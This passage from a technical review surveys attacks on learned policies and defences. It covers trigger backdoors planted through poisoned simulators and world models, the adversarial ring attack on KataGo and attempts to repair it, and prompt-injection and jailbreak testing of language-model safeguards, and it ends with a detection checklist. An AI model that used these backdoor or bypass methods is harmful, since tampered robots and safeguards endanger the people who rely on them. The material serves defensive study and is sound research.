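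| Tasks, all in simulation | Steps with the trigger | Extra steps with random actions | Target action when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Atari games | 0.3% | 0.12–0.23% | 97.6–99.9% |
| Three standard robot-control tasks | 1% | 0.19–2.0% | 92.4–98.5% |
| Junction crossing and carrying a ball on a plate | 1% | 1.7–2.3% | 92.3–93.2% |

These policies learned with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. With another algorithm, DQN, the attack's success rate on one Atari game was 74% at the lower trigger rate. The largest loss of ordinary performance on the table's tasks was 11%, and a developer without a clean simulator would have nothing to compare the policy's performance with. On one of the robot tasks, the attack's success rate was only 40% with the shortest spells of random actions, and showing the trigger twice as often, in 2% of steps, didn't raise it.

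The researchers then moved two of the policies to real robots with depth cameras. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. A small wheeled robot that normally waited for another robot to cross the junction drove forward and hit the other robot. A larger robot carrying a ball on a plate spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. This shows that the backdoor can survive the move to real hardware, but the researchers give only videos and plots of the robots' speeds as evidence, with no success rate. They had also built the real and simulated rooms to match closely.

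A developer might catch this attack in the training logs. About 66,000 of the junction policy's two million training steps contained the trigger or random actions. When the policy responds to the trigger as the attacker intends, the simulated world stands still for a step. When it doesn't, the robot's movement stops matching its commands. The researchers argue, reasonably, that an attacker could disguise these signs as domain randomization, but they didn't test whether this would fool a reviewer.

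### Faults that spread through world models

Developers use world models to turn a limited set of recordings into many more training examples. Liu and colleagues argue that one poisoned world model could produce many poisoned examples and affect policies that weren't trained on the original recordings, but they don't test this. The effect would depend on how the developer uses the model. For example, if an attacker alters 10 of 1,000 recordings and the developer generates 200 variations of each recording, 2,000 of the 200,000 generated examples are faulty, or 1%, even if every variation of an altered recording is faulty. The share grows only if the developer uses the altered recordings more than the others, perhaps because they show rare situations.

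*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which someone sells recordings of people operating robots by remote control, after making tiny changes to the video frames. The recordings look safe and, by the attack's definition, a policy trained directly on them must be safe too. The fault appears only when the developer gives the frames to a world model as a starting point.

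The team attacked two kinds of world model. The first generates demonstrations from written instructions, and the altered frames made it show dangerous behaviour in response to a harmless instruction. The team offers only a proof of concept for this attack. The second kind predicts the result of each action, and its predictions broke down unless the policy chose the attacker's action. This penalises the policy for choosing any other action, much as Daze does. The team used these models to train a reinforcement-learning policy that had a working backdoor. The attacker needs full access to the world model, which is realistic when developers use a public one.

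An attacker could also tamper with the world model and offer it for download. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, altered a model so that it treats any image containing the trigger as one particular ordinary situation. It then predicts that every action except the one the attacker wants leads to a bad outcome. The developer's controller comes to choose that action, even though the developer trains and tests it only on clean data.

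In the strongest settings, the attack controlled 100% of the steps in which the trigger was present, and the controller kept at least about 75% of its success on ordinary tasks. Moderate retraining on clean data could leave the backdoor in place, but retraining heavy enough to remove it badly damaged normal control. *TrojanWorld* (2026), which describes a similar attack, also found no procedure that fully removed the backdoor and preserved normal performance. Riaño and colleagues added their triggers digitally or inside a simulator and did not test printed patterns in front of a real camera.

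*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that language models trained on poisoned text rarely reproduced the poison in the synthetic data they generated, even when 40% of their training data was poisoned. The attacker couldn't control the questions developers used to generate the data, and most of them were unrelated to the poisoned subject. Rathbun and colleagues' attacker avoids this problem by altering the frames that the world model takes as input. Taking starting frames from a different supplier would therefore block that attack, but not a backdoor in the model's weights.

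### Safety filters trained on synthetic prompts

Language-model developers also train safety filters on generated data. For its 2025 constitutional classifiers, Anthropic listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then used a language model to generate prompts and answers for each kind in many styles and languages. The permitted examples are important for avoiding artefacts. If only the harmful examples had an unusual style, a filter could learn to recognize the style and miss the same harmful requests in plain words.

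Outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype of Anthropic's filters, which learned largely from synthetic examples. None found a universal method, meaning one that worked on nearly all the forbidden questions, but a participant in a later public challenge did. Anthropic's 2026 successor checks each answer together with the prompt that led to it, refuses fewer harmless requests and costs much less to run. Its red team found one serious weakness but no universal method. These results are good, but they don't show whether knowing how Anthropic generated the synthetic examples would help an attacker.

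### A checklist for the pipeline

Five checks cover most of the problems described here, and each has a blind spot.

1. Keep provenance records. For every map, asset, recording and model file, record who made it, which version it is, and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This catches later tampering but not a supplier who was dishonest from the start. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) adds that signed models are probably not enough, because some models learn from the outputs of others and can pass poison along. The records should therefore also name the model that generated each synthetic example.

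2. Rebuild the simulator from source. Read the code, compile it, and check that it gives the same results as the supplied version from the same random seeds. This catches code that exists only in the distributed program or on a cloud provider's machines. It misses malicious code that a reviewer mistakes for domain randomization. Nobody can read a world model's weights in this way, and retraining one may be out of reach. Rathbun and colleagues report that its developers used 4,096 high-end graphics processors to train one such model, Cosmos Predict 2.5.

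3. Compare policies trained in two independent simulators. Run both policies in the same scenarios and investigate where they disagree. This can reveal artefacts that exist in only one simulator, although many disagreements will be harmless differences in convention. It misses any fault in a map or physics library that both simulators use. It also misses a backdoor unless the trigger happens to appear in the test.

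4. Search for triggers. Add objects and patterns to the scene and look for any that make the policy do the same thing whatever else is happening. Blind search won't get far. The trigger in the Atari games was a checkerboard of 6 by 6 pixels, and even with only black and white pixels there are about 69 billion patterns of that size. With a simulator like Daze, the tester can start with the stored training images, because the trigger must be in some of them. That shortcut fails for a poisoned world model, whose trigger the developer never sees. A pattern that changes the policy's behaviour isn't proof of tampering either, since the patches in the previous section did the same to models that nobody had tampered with.

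5. Test with suspected cues removed. Retrain without the cue, then test on data from a different source, because scores on the original data may hardly change. This misses cues that nobody suspects. Software that estimates which inputs a model relies on can suggest candidates, but its answers may be unstable. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, studied six cases in which a popular tool picked the same top features every time. When they restricted the tool to traffic that obeyed the network's rules, the average overlap between runs fell from 1.0 to 0.575.

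A developer can measure how well these checks work by having one team plant a harmless backdoor and another team look for it. Daze suits this test because it is a short piece of code wrapped around an ordinary simulator. The searching team should also receive some clean simulators, so that the developer learns how often the team raises false alarms.

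## Training on randomized and adversarial scenarios

Once a red team has found a failure, the developer usually changes the training scenarios and trains the model again. The three main ways to choose the new scenarios are to draw them at random, to search for those where the policy does worst, and to search for those where it falls furthest short of what another policy could achieve. These methods have different objectives and can favour different policies on the same evidence.

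### Three objectives and one example

Let C(*p*, *s*) be the cost of policy *p* in scenario *s*, counting crashes, delays and anything else the developer wants to avoid.

- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost, Σ Q(*s*) · C(*p*, *s*), where Q(*s*) is the probability that the generator draws scenario *s*.
- Robust reinforcement learning minimizes the worst cost, which is the largest C(*p*, *s*) in any scenario.
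- Regret-based environment design minimizes the largest regret, C(*p*, *s*) − B(*s*), where B(*s*) is the lowest cost that any available policy achieves in scenario *s*.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trace the three objectives to older rules for making decisions under ignorance, which they credit to Laplace, Wald and Savage respectively.

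Suppose a developer has to choose between two driving policies. Situation A is ordinary traffic. In situation B another car pulls out sharply, and a driver who has kept some distance can avoid it. In situation C a crash is unavoidable. The penalty for a crash is 10.

| | A | B | C | Average cost | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 90% | 9% | 1% | | | |
| Policy 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 7 |
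| Policy 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 2.17 | 10 | 2 |
| Lowest achievable cost | 0 | 3 | 10 | | | |

Policy 1 has the better average because it saves a little time in ordinary traffic, although it crashes whenever B occurs. Both policies have the same worst cost because both crash in C. Policy 2 has the lower maximum regret. It loses at most 2 points that it could have avoided, in ordinary traffic, while policy 1 loses 7 such points in B.

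The tie shows why impossible scenarios are a problem for training. An attacker rewarded for the policy's loss can maximize its score by staging C every time, but the policy learns nothing from C because no action helps. Under the regret objective, C scores zero because neither policy could have done better there.

The worst-case objective can also favour a model that is too cautious to be useful. A third policy that leaves the car parked would have a cost of 9 in every situation, because nobody gets where they are going. Its worst cost is lower than that of either other policy, so the worst-case objective favours it. Its largest regret is also 9, in ordinary traffic, so the regret objective still favours policy 2.

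The average has a different weakness, because an opponent can change how often A and B occur. If the opponent stages B often enough to raise its share from 9% to more than 22%, at the expense of A, policy 2 becomes the better policy on average too.

Choosing training scenarios by regret can also miss problems, because regret gives no weight to a scenario in which every available policy fails, even if a lower speed limit or better brakes would have prevented the failure. The developer should keep a list of those scenarios and look for fixes other than training.

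### Hard scenarios that another policy can solve

In practice nobody knows the lowest achievable cost of a scenario. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second policy, in a method they call PAIRED. They tested it mainly on small grid mazes, where training works like this:

1. A network called the adversary builds a maze by choosing where to put the start, the goal and the blocks.
2. Two policies each try the maze several times. One is the protagonist, which the developer wants to train, and the other is the antagonist, which exists only for comparison.
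3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. A learning algorithm rewards the adversary and the antagonist for a large difference, and the protagonist for a small one.

If the adversary builds an unsolvable maze, both policies score zero and the adversary gets no reward. Faster solutions score higher, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, those mazes get harder.

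Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly give their best response, the protagonist's policy minimizes the largest regret. They also prove that minimizing the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and the gap between success and failure scores is wider than the range of scores within either. The two-policy example meets these conditions, with penalties of 0 to 3 for successes and 10 for failures. But training several networks against each other may never reach an equilibrium, so the first proof doesn't guarantee what a real training run will produce.

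The team then tested the trained policies on mazes that a person had designed. In one called Labyrinth, the PAIRED policies reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for policies trained against a worst-case adversary and none for those trained on random mazes. In another, the PAIRED policies succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none, so even the PAIRED policies failed in most trials on both mazes. Random placement could have produced either maze, but it almost never produces long corridors. PAIRED therefore improved coverage of combinations that the generator allowed but rarely drew.

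A second experiment, on a simulated hopping robot, showed that a worst-case adversary can make a task impossible if nothing restrains it. The adversary applied twisting forces to the robot's joints, and the team gradually raised its strength. At full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary had no incentive to make the task impossible.

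The antagonist only approximates the best possible policy. If a scenario is solvable but neither policy has learned to solve it, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building it. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED needed changes, including bonuses for less predictable choices, to perform about as well as methods that store and replay useful scenarios.

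All three objectives also cover only scenarios that the generator can produce. Suppose policy 2 crashes in situation D and policy 1 doesn't. If the generator can't produce D, every number in the table stays the same and policy 2 still does better on regret. A stronger search during training doesn't help, because it searches the same set of scenarios.

### A perfect simulator with an opponent missing

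In the board game Go, this problem arises without simulator errors, because a program that applies the rules simulates the game perfectly. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its simulator could play out any legal game, but its training games rarely included moves that KataGo itself wouldn't make.

There was some reason to expect self-play to be enough, since idealized forms of it provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and in Go each player is already trying to beat the other. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the weights. It started against older versions of KataGo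 that played without search and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a second attacker. This one lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then captured the whole ring.

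The ring attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, where KataGo examines about that many positions before each move. The team estimates that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. At 10 million steps, the attack still won 72% of games. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beat KataGo by reaching positions the program had rarely encountered. Human experts later learned the ring attack and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several leading Go programs.

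KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains the weakness in an edited podcast interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones generally survives if it encloses two secure empty spaces, called eyes. A rule of thumb for judging whether an eye is secure works for ordinary groups but fails for a group that loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network applies the pattern it learned from ordinary groups. People are fooled at first too, but most understand the exception once somebody explains it.

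### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the weakness. The first was to start some of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. KataGo's developer had been doing this since December 2022, at first in 0.08% of games and later in a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker lost every game against the repaired KataGo. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against this version, using 8% as much computing as the defence, its win rate rose to 92%.

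They also found a different attack on the same version. KataGo gave away two stones, apparently because it predicted that it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. One of the network's inputs marks moves that this rule forbids, but the network had not learned when the rule matters, probably because it almost never decides a game.

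For the second defence, the team trained the defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The final defender won most of its games against each earlier attacker, partly because its training data still included games from those rounds. The team then trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. Using less than 5% as much computing as the defender, it won 81% of games at 512 search steps.

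For the third defence, the team trained a Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might cause the problem because a large ring spans many neighbourhoods. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, but the new program also lost to a version of the ring attack.

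| Defence | Attacker | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Stones-as-gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Retuned ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
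| Nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Retuned ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

At 4,096 steps or more, the nine-round defender's results differed so much between the two attackers that testing only one would have been misleading. Extra search almost stopped the new attacker, so the 81% figure alone makes the defence look worse than it was. But the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games when the defender used sixteen times as much search, after using 26% as much computing as the defender.

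Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with different ring sizes and different shapes of stones inside. A person who understands one variation can handle the others, but the defender learned the ones it had trained on and generalized poorly to new ones. Wu describes an explosion of combinations, since each group can have different spaces, neighbours and escape routes.

The defences still helped. Tseng and colleagues found that any fixed attack was easy to block, and that each defence made a successful attack harder to train. An opponent who could only copy a published attack would have failed against the repaired KataGo. The attacks that worked came from opponents who could query the defended network and keep training, so the protection this kind of repair offers depends largely on the opponent's level of access, as rated earlier.

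### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has continued to train on hand-made examples of rings and similar shapes. Wu says in the interview that it now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the problem "still unsolved" as a matter of research, because some combination of a shape's size and surroundings will still produce a mistake.

KataGo has also become stronger in general. Its training log lists a new network in March 2026 and a larger one in April, which it began using for self-play. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in its notice *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo adopted a transformer design that summer and that it misreads complicated fights less often. The notice doesn't mention ring attacks.

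The new design may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* found that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers defended better against the ring attacker than a purely convolutional one. However, the original attacker also won only 2.5% of games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer at 512 search steps, and a retrained attacker then won 78% at 65,536 steps. Finding out whether the 2026 networks are safer would require training a new attacker against them and reporting its win rate at several search settings.

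### Where adversarial training has worked

The strongest recent evidence for adversarial training comes from computer vision. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained small networks on simple computer-generated scenes to estimate which way a surface faced, pick out chairs in a room, or locate the joints of a human figure. Between 13 and 69 numbers controlled features of each scene such as lighting, layout, shapes and poses.

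During training, 16 automatic searchers looked for settings that produced large errors. Each batch contained 14 scenes from each searcher and 32 random ones. At intervals, the program replaced searchers that had found only small errors or had settled too close to another searcher. Nugent and Deng designed the generators so that every scene was solvable, which let them minimize the worst error directly, without a second policy.

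They then attacked the trained networks with new searches, using six methods and testing a million scenes per method on each network. They also tested every network on the worst scenes found for the others, which brought the total to 150 million scenes for each task.

| Task | Worst error, random training | Worst error, adversarial training | Median error, random training | Median error, adversarial training |
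|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface direction (degrees) | 43.4 | 27 | 0.89 | 1.7 |
| Chairs, simple rooms (log loss) | 4.78 | 2.16 | 0.0000055 | 0.000019 |
| Chairs, crowded rooms (log loss) | 2.50 | 0.87 | 0.000019 | 0.000056 |
| Human joints (millimetres) | 742 | 389 | 16 | 27 |

Across the four tasks, adversarial training cut the worst error by a factor of 2.11 on average. Two other methods, which drew random scenes and gave more weight to the difficult ones, helped much less. One reason is that the searchers generated new examples where the network was weak. In the surface task, the 0.1% of regions that adversarial training visited most received 176 times as many examples as under random training, so a random generator would have had to run 176 times as long to match that.

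The repair was incomplete. An average joint error of 39 centimetres would still be dangerous if a robot relied on it, and two of the attack methods succeeded on the simple chair task when given enough queries. Training was also unreliable. In a repeat of the surface task, 2 of 15 training runs produced networks with a worst error above 40 degrees. On the scenes that caused those errors, networks from other runs were wrong by only 15.7 degrees on average. A developer could therefore train several networks and keep the most robust one, as long as they then test it with a new search.

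These results suggest that adversarial training does more than move a weakness somewhere else. But the searches stayed within the settings that the generator used for training, and each scene was a single still image. Nugent and Deng leave transfer to the real world for future work. Their result supports the narrower conclusion that adversarial training can improve thin coverage within a generator's range when a modest number of settings describes everything the opponent can do. The result for the retrained ANYmal controller, whose attackers also had tight limits, is consistent with this conclusion.

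*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a result closer to the one in Go. It studies a decoder, which is software that uses check measurements to work out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Adversarial training reduced the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and almost eliminated the weak point that attacker had used most. A newly trained attacker then found another weak point at a different measurement.

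### Transfer to physical vehicles

In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019) tested adversarial training on physical model cars at 1:25 scale. They trained a policy in simulation to control two cars leading groups of traffic into a roundabout, then ran it on the model cars. They compared training with random noise against training with an adversary that altered the policy's observations, its commands, or both.

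The three adversarially trained policies got vehicles through in 21.4 to 22.1 seconds on average, compared with 22.8 seconds for the policy trained without any disturbance and 23.0 to 25.8 seconds for the three trained with random noise. In this case, adversarial training prepared the policy for real cars better than randomization did.

But the fastest policy, trained against an adversary that altered only its observations, was the only one that crashed, with 10 crashes over 26 trials. The training reward penalized delay, stopping, jerky driving and speeding but not collisions, so making a policy robust on that measure did not directly discourage crashes. A developer should check what the reward includes before relying on any of the three objectives.

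The physical tests used random delays and group sizes, and nobody tried to make the cars crash. Like the self-play driving results, these tests are evidence only about ordinary conditions.

### Training against several opponents

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play gets stuck because a program faces only one opponent, which has the same strengths and judges positions the same way. One possible remedy is to train against a population of policies with different strategies. Their own rounds of attack and defence added only one new attacker at a time, and each attacker found another version of the ring. They suggest methods for developing many strategies during training but did not test them.

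*GPT-Red* (2026) offers some evidence from language models. It trained an attacker to write prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a model's input to divert it from its task, while defending models learned to resist them. The defenders became steadily more resistant on tests kept out of training. Those that faced trained attackers improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The attackers often settled on a narrow class of tricks, but training each one against several defenders made the attacks more diverse.

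This could plausibly carry over to driving, where a trick that works on one policy may fail on another. But a driver can't try thousands of variations as easily as someone writing text, and many variations are physically impossible. The range of opponents that matters is therefore different, so a driving developer would have to test the idea separately.

The setting matters as well as the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that selects the two together for two-player games. In a driving simulator, this could mean pairing an aggressive driver with a narrow junction, where a collision is hard to avoid, instead of sampling the driver and the road independently. This would find more of the harmful pairs that testing one condition at a time misses, but only among the drivers and roads in the simulator.

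### The price of robustness

Finding new attacks can take far more computing than training a model to resist them. In the nine-round Go experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. PAIRED trains three networks to obtain one useful policy. Nugent and Deng avoided most of this extra computing by using every scene their searchers tried as a training example, so training was about as fast as with random sampling.

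Models trained on these scenarios often perform somewhat worse on ordinary data. The quantum decoder's accuracy on normal data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. In the vision experiments, the median error roughly doubled or tripled but remained small, rising by 11 millimetres for human joints. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how often the hard cases arise and whether someone can cause them.

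The loss can be much larger when the adversary is too strong, as it was for the hopping robot. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, propose a way to restrain it without setting a fixed limit. Their adversary maximizes

(total cost to the controller) / (total squared size of the disturbances).

If the adversary doubles every push, the denominator quadruples, so the ratio rises only if the controller's cost more than quadruples. This rewards the adversary for finding small pushes that do a lot of damage. On a simulated double pendulum, the resulting controller had the lowest cost of any method tested at every strength of push, including one beyond the training range. It also did best in eight of nine combinations of masses, although training had never varied the masses. The advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum, and Lee and Lee ran no physical tests.

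Developers also control how much adversarial training reduces ordinary performance by choosing what share of training it makes up. KataGo's share was well under 1%, the ANYmal team gave each run a 5% chance of being adversarial, and Tseng and colleagues used adversarial scenarios in 18% of games. In Nugent and Deng's vision tasks, the share was 87.5%. These systems differ greatly, so none of the figures is a safe default. A developer can train versions of the same model with different shares, then plot each version's ordinary performance and how much computing a newly trained attacker needs to beat it.

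## Testing on withheld scenarios and reading the result

After training a model on known attacks, a developer needs to check whether the model learned anything more general. The repaired Go programs beat the attacks they had trained on but lost to new ones, so the test needs scenarios that were not in the training. Withheld scenarios are test scenarios, or the means of generating them, that someone keeps from the developer, the opponent or both.

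Hiding tests from the developer makes a pass more meaningful, because the developer can't train the model to pass tests they haven't seen. Hiding the training scenarios from an opponent is much less useful, because it slows the opponent's search for weaknesses but doesn't remove any.

### What to withhold, and from whom

A tester can withhold anything from a few random numbers to an entire simulator:

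| What is secret | What a pass suggests, if it was secret from the developer | What an opponent has to do, if it was secret from them |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | The model has not memorized particular scenarios | Almost nothing, because opponents choose their own scenarios |
| Parameter ranges | The model copes with values that training may have lacked | Try several values, such as different road surfaces |
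| Scenario families | The training carries over to kinds of events the developer did not prepare for | Guess which kinds of events the training lacked |
| The generator | The model does not depend on the quirks of one simulator | Build a substitute, or experiment on the real system |

For the Tartu driving policy, new seeds would produce new traffic on roads with the same range of friction. A withheld range could add icy roads, and a withheld family could contain pedestrians who react to the car. The CARLA simulator served as a separate generator, and the policy often got stuck there.

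People who did not build the training simulator should write the withheld scenarios. If the same team does both, the test will probably leave out anything the team forgot to simulate. A company can have a separate group write the scenarios, and a competition organizer or a regulator can write them for several companies at once.

### Guessing which attacks still work

Suppose there are ten families of attack on a driving policy, such as staged braking, fake roadworks and projected patterns. The developer hardens the policy against five of these families, and it then withstands every attack from those five but none from the rest.

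An opponent who knows which five of the ten families the developer hardened succeeds on the first try. One who doesn't know has to pick a family at random, with a 50% chance of success, and move on to another if it fails. The chance of failing twice is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%, so the opponent succeeds within two tries 78% of the time. The chance of failing three times is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or 8%, so the opponent succeeds within three tries 92% of the time. The average number of tries needed is 1.8, so keeping the choice of families secret adds less than one try on average.

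Secrecy helps more when a failed attempt is dangerous for the opponent. If the police have a 50% chance of permanently stopping the opponent after each failure, the uninformed opponent's overall chance of success falls from 100% to 68%. Secrecy helps less when opponents share what they learn, as did the Go players who beat leading programs with an attack that a computer had found. Every car in a fleet may also run the same policy, so an attack that works on one can work on all of them.

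Hardening three more families would reduce the uninformed opponent's chance of success to 20% with one try and 53% with three. The informed opponent would still succeed every time until the developer hardened the last family.

The same arithmetic shows why hidden tests are useful. A tester who secretly picks three of the ten families will catch the original developer 92% of the time. But if the developer learns the three picks in advance, they can pass by hardening only those families.

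### Relying on a secret

Cryptographers have a long-standing rule against relying on this kind of secrecy. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. A key makes a good secret because it is short and random, and its owner can replace it quickly if it leaks.

A training simulator makes a poor secret key. Many employees know how it works, published papers describe large parts of it, and an outsider can infer some of its settings from the policy's behaviour. If the details leak, the developer can change them only by retraining the model. The seeds for a hidden test are much more like a key, since the tester can draw new ones for every test.

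A developer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing everything. Withholding the details of a newly found attack gives the developer time to retrain the model before people with no technical skill can copy the attack. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding and reporting faults. For example, the list of things missing from Gigaflow came largely from competitors who had read its developers' paper. A reasonable compromise is to keep some details private but judge the model's safety as if the opponent knew them all.

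### Defences that change at random

A developer could instead make the defence unpredictable. In the ten-family example, each car could draw a new set of five hardened families before every trip. Even an opponent who knows the method would then have only a one-in-two chance of success on each try. However, this works only if no single attack succeeds against most versions of the defence.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for such attacks on image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. One defence they studied resized each image at random and added a random border, which allowed more than 12,000 arrangements. A change to the image that fooled the classifier under one arrangement might fail under another. The team therefore calculated which change would do most damage under each of many random arrangements, averaged the results, and adjusted the image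 in that direction. Repeating this reduced the classifier's accuracy on the altered images to zero. Of the nine defences of various kinds in the study, the team broke six completely and one partly.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues later gave a reason for this weakness in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). A developer has to train the classifier to give the right answer whatever the random change. As the classifier gets better at this, the random change affects it less and so interferes less with an attack. Randomized driving policies could have the same problem. If all the versions drive well, they may be similar enough to share weaknesses.

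Defences for language models have also done badly against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, even though most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks.

Randomness can protect a model when the guarantee doesn't depend on surprising the attacker. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) classify many noisy copies of an image and take a majority vote. They prove, with high statistical confidence, that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the result, even if the attacker knows the whole method. The proof does not cover changes in an opponent's behavior, such as a driver braking at the wrong moment.

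To test a randomized defence fairly, a red team should know how the randomization works and be able to train against as many random draws as it likes. The developer should withhold only the draw it will use in the final test.

### When hiding the rule hurts the person hiding it

Economists and computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from a rule. Hiding the rule doesn't always help the decision-maker.

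For example, suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is at least 50, and any applicant can easily inflate their score by up to 10 points. If the lender publishes a threshold of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more will pass, inflating their score if necessary, and nobody else can. If the lender keeps the threshold secret, an applicant with a true score of 55 may think 55 is enough, not inflate it, and be rejected even though the lender wanted to accept them.

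In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) use the term "price of opacity" for the increase in errors caused by keeping the decision rule secret. They give conditions under which secrecy does increase errors and the decision-maker should therefore publish the rule.

These results apply to a tester and a developer better than to a developer and an attacker. Many loan applicants deserve a loan, and the lender benefits when they know how to qualify, whereas a developer gains nothing by helping an attacker cause a crash. But an honest developer who doesn't know that a policy must cope with ice may build a safe car that fails a secret test on ice, or may spend money preparing for conditions the tester doesn't care about. The tester can prevent this by publishing the requirement, such as safe braking on friction coefficients down to 0.1, while keeping the specific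 roads, speeds and traffic secret.

### What a clean result shows

If a model fails in a proportion *p* of randomly drawn scenarios, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* passes. This rate is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To get the limit below one in a million, the tester needs about three million tests without a failure.

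This limit applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way as the tests. The ANYmal robot withstood all 1,000 random pushes, which gives a limit of 0.3% for pushes of that kind, but the trained attacker toppled it every time. Both results are correct because the attacker did not choose its pushes at random.

A model's failure rate can be far higher against an opponent than in ordinary use. If a car encounters a certain state once in 10 million trips and that state causes a failure half the time, ordinary driving produces 5 such failures per 100 million trips. An opponent who can create the state at will raises the failure rate to 50%, which is 10 million times as high.

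Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this weakness. A tester running a million random trips would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one such failure, and would need about 60 million trips for a 95% chance. But a tester who suspected the state and staged it five times would have a 97% chance of seeing a failure. The assumption list can suggest which rare states to stage.

The 3/*n* limit also assumes that the model stays the same throughout, so strictly speaking, a developer who retrains the model has to start counting again. If the developer tuned the model on the test scenarios, the limit doesn't hold even for scenarios of the same kind.

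### How a hidden test wears out

Every result a developer receives from a hidden test reveals something about the test, and naming the scenarios the model failed reveals the most. Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 hidden scenarios, and the developer gets the list and fixes those 100 cases individually. The model could then pass nearly all of the hidden scenarios while still failing 10% of new ones.

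An overall score reveals much less about the withheld scenarios, but it can still mislead after repeated attempts. If a policy's true pass rate is 90%, luck will typically shift its score on 1,000 random scenarios by about one percentage point in either direction. A developer who submits nine equally good policies and keeps the highest score will overstate the pass rate by 1.4 points on average, if the luck is independent each time. With 100 submissions, the overstatement is 2.4 points. To address this, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed in *The Ladder* that a new score be announced only when it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin, which prevents developers from learning from small changes in the score.

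Repeated submissions often do little damage in practice. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 machine-learning competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public test scores. Most entrants were presumably trying to build a good model rather than extract the answers, but a company whose product launch depends on one test has a stronger motive to extract them.

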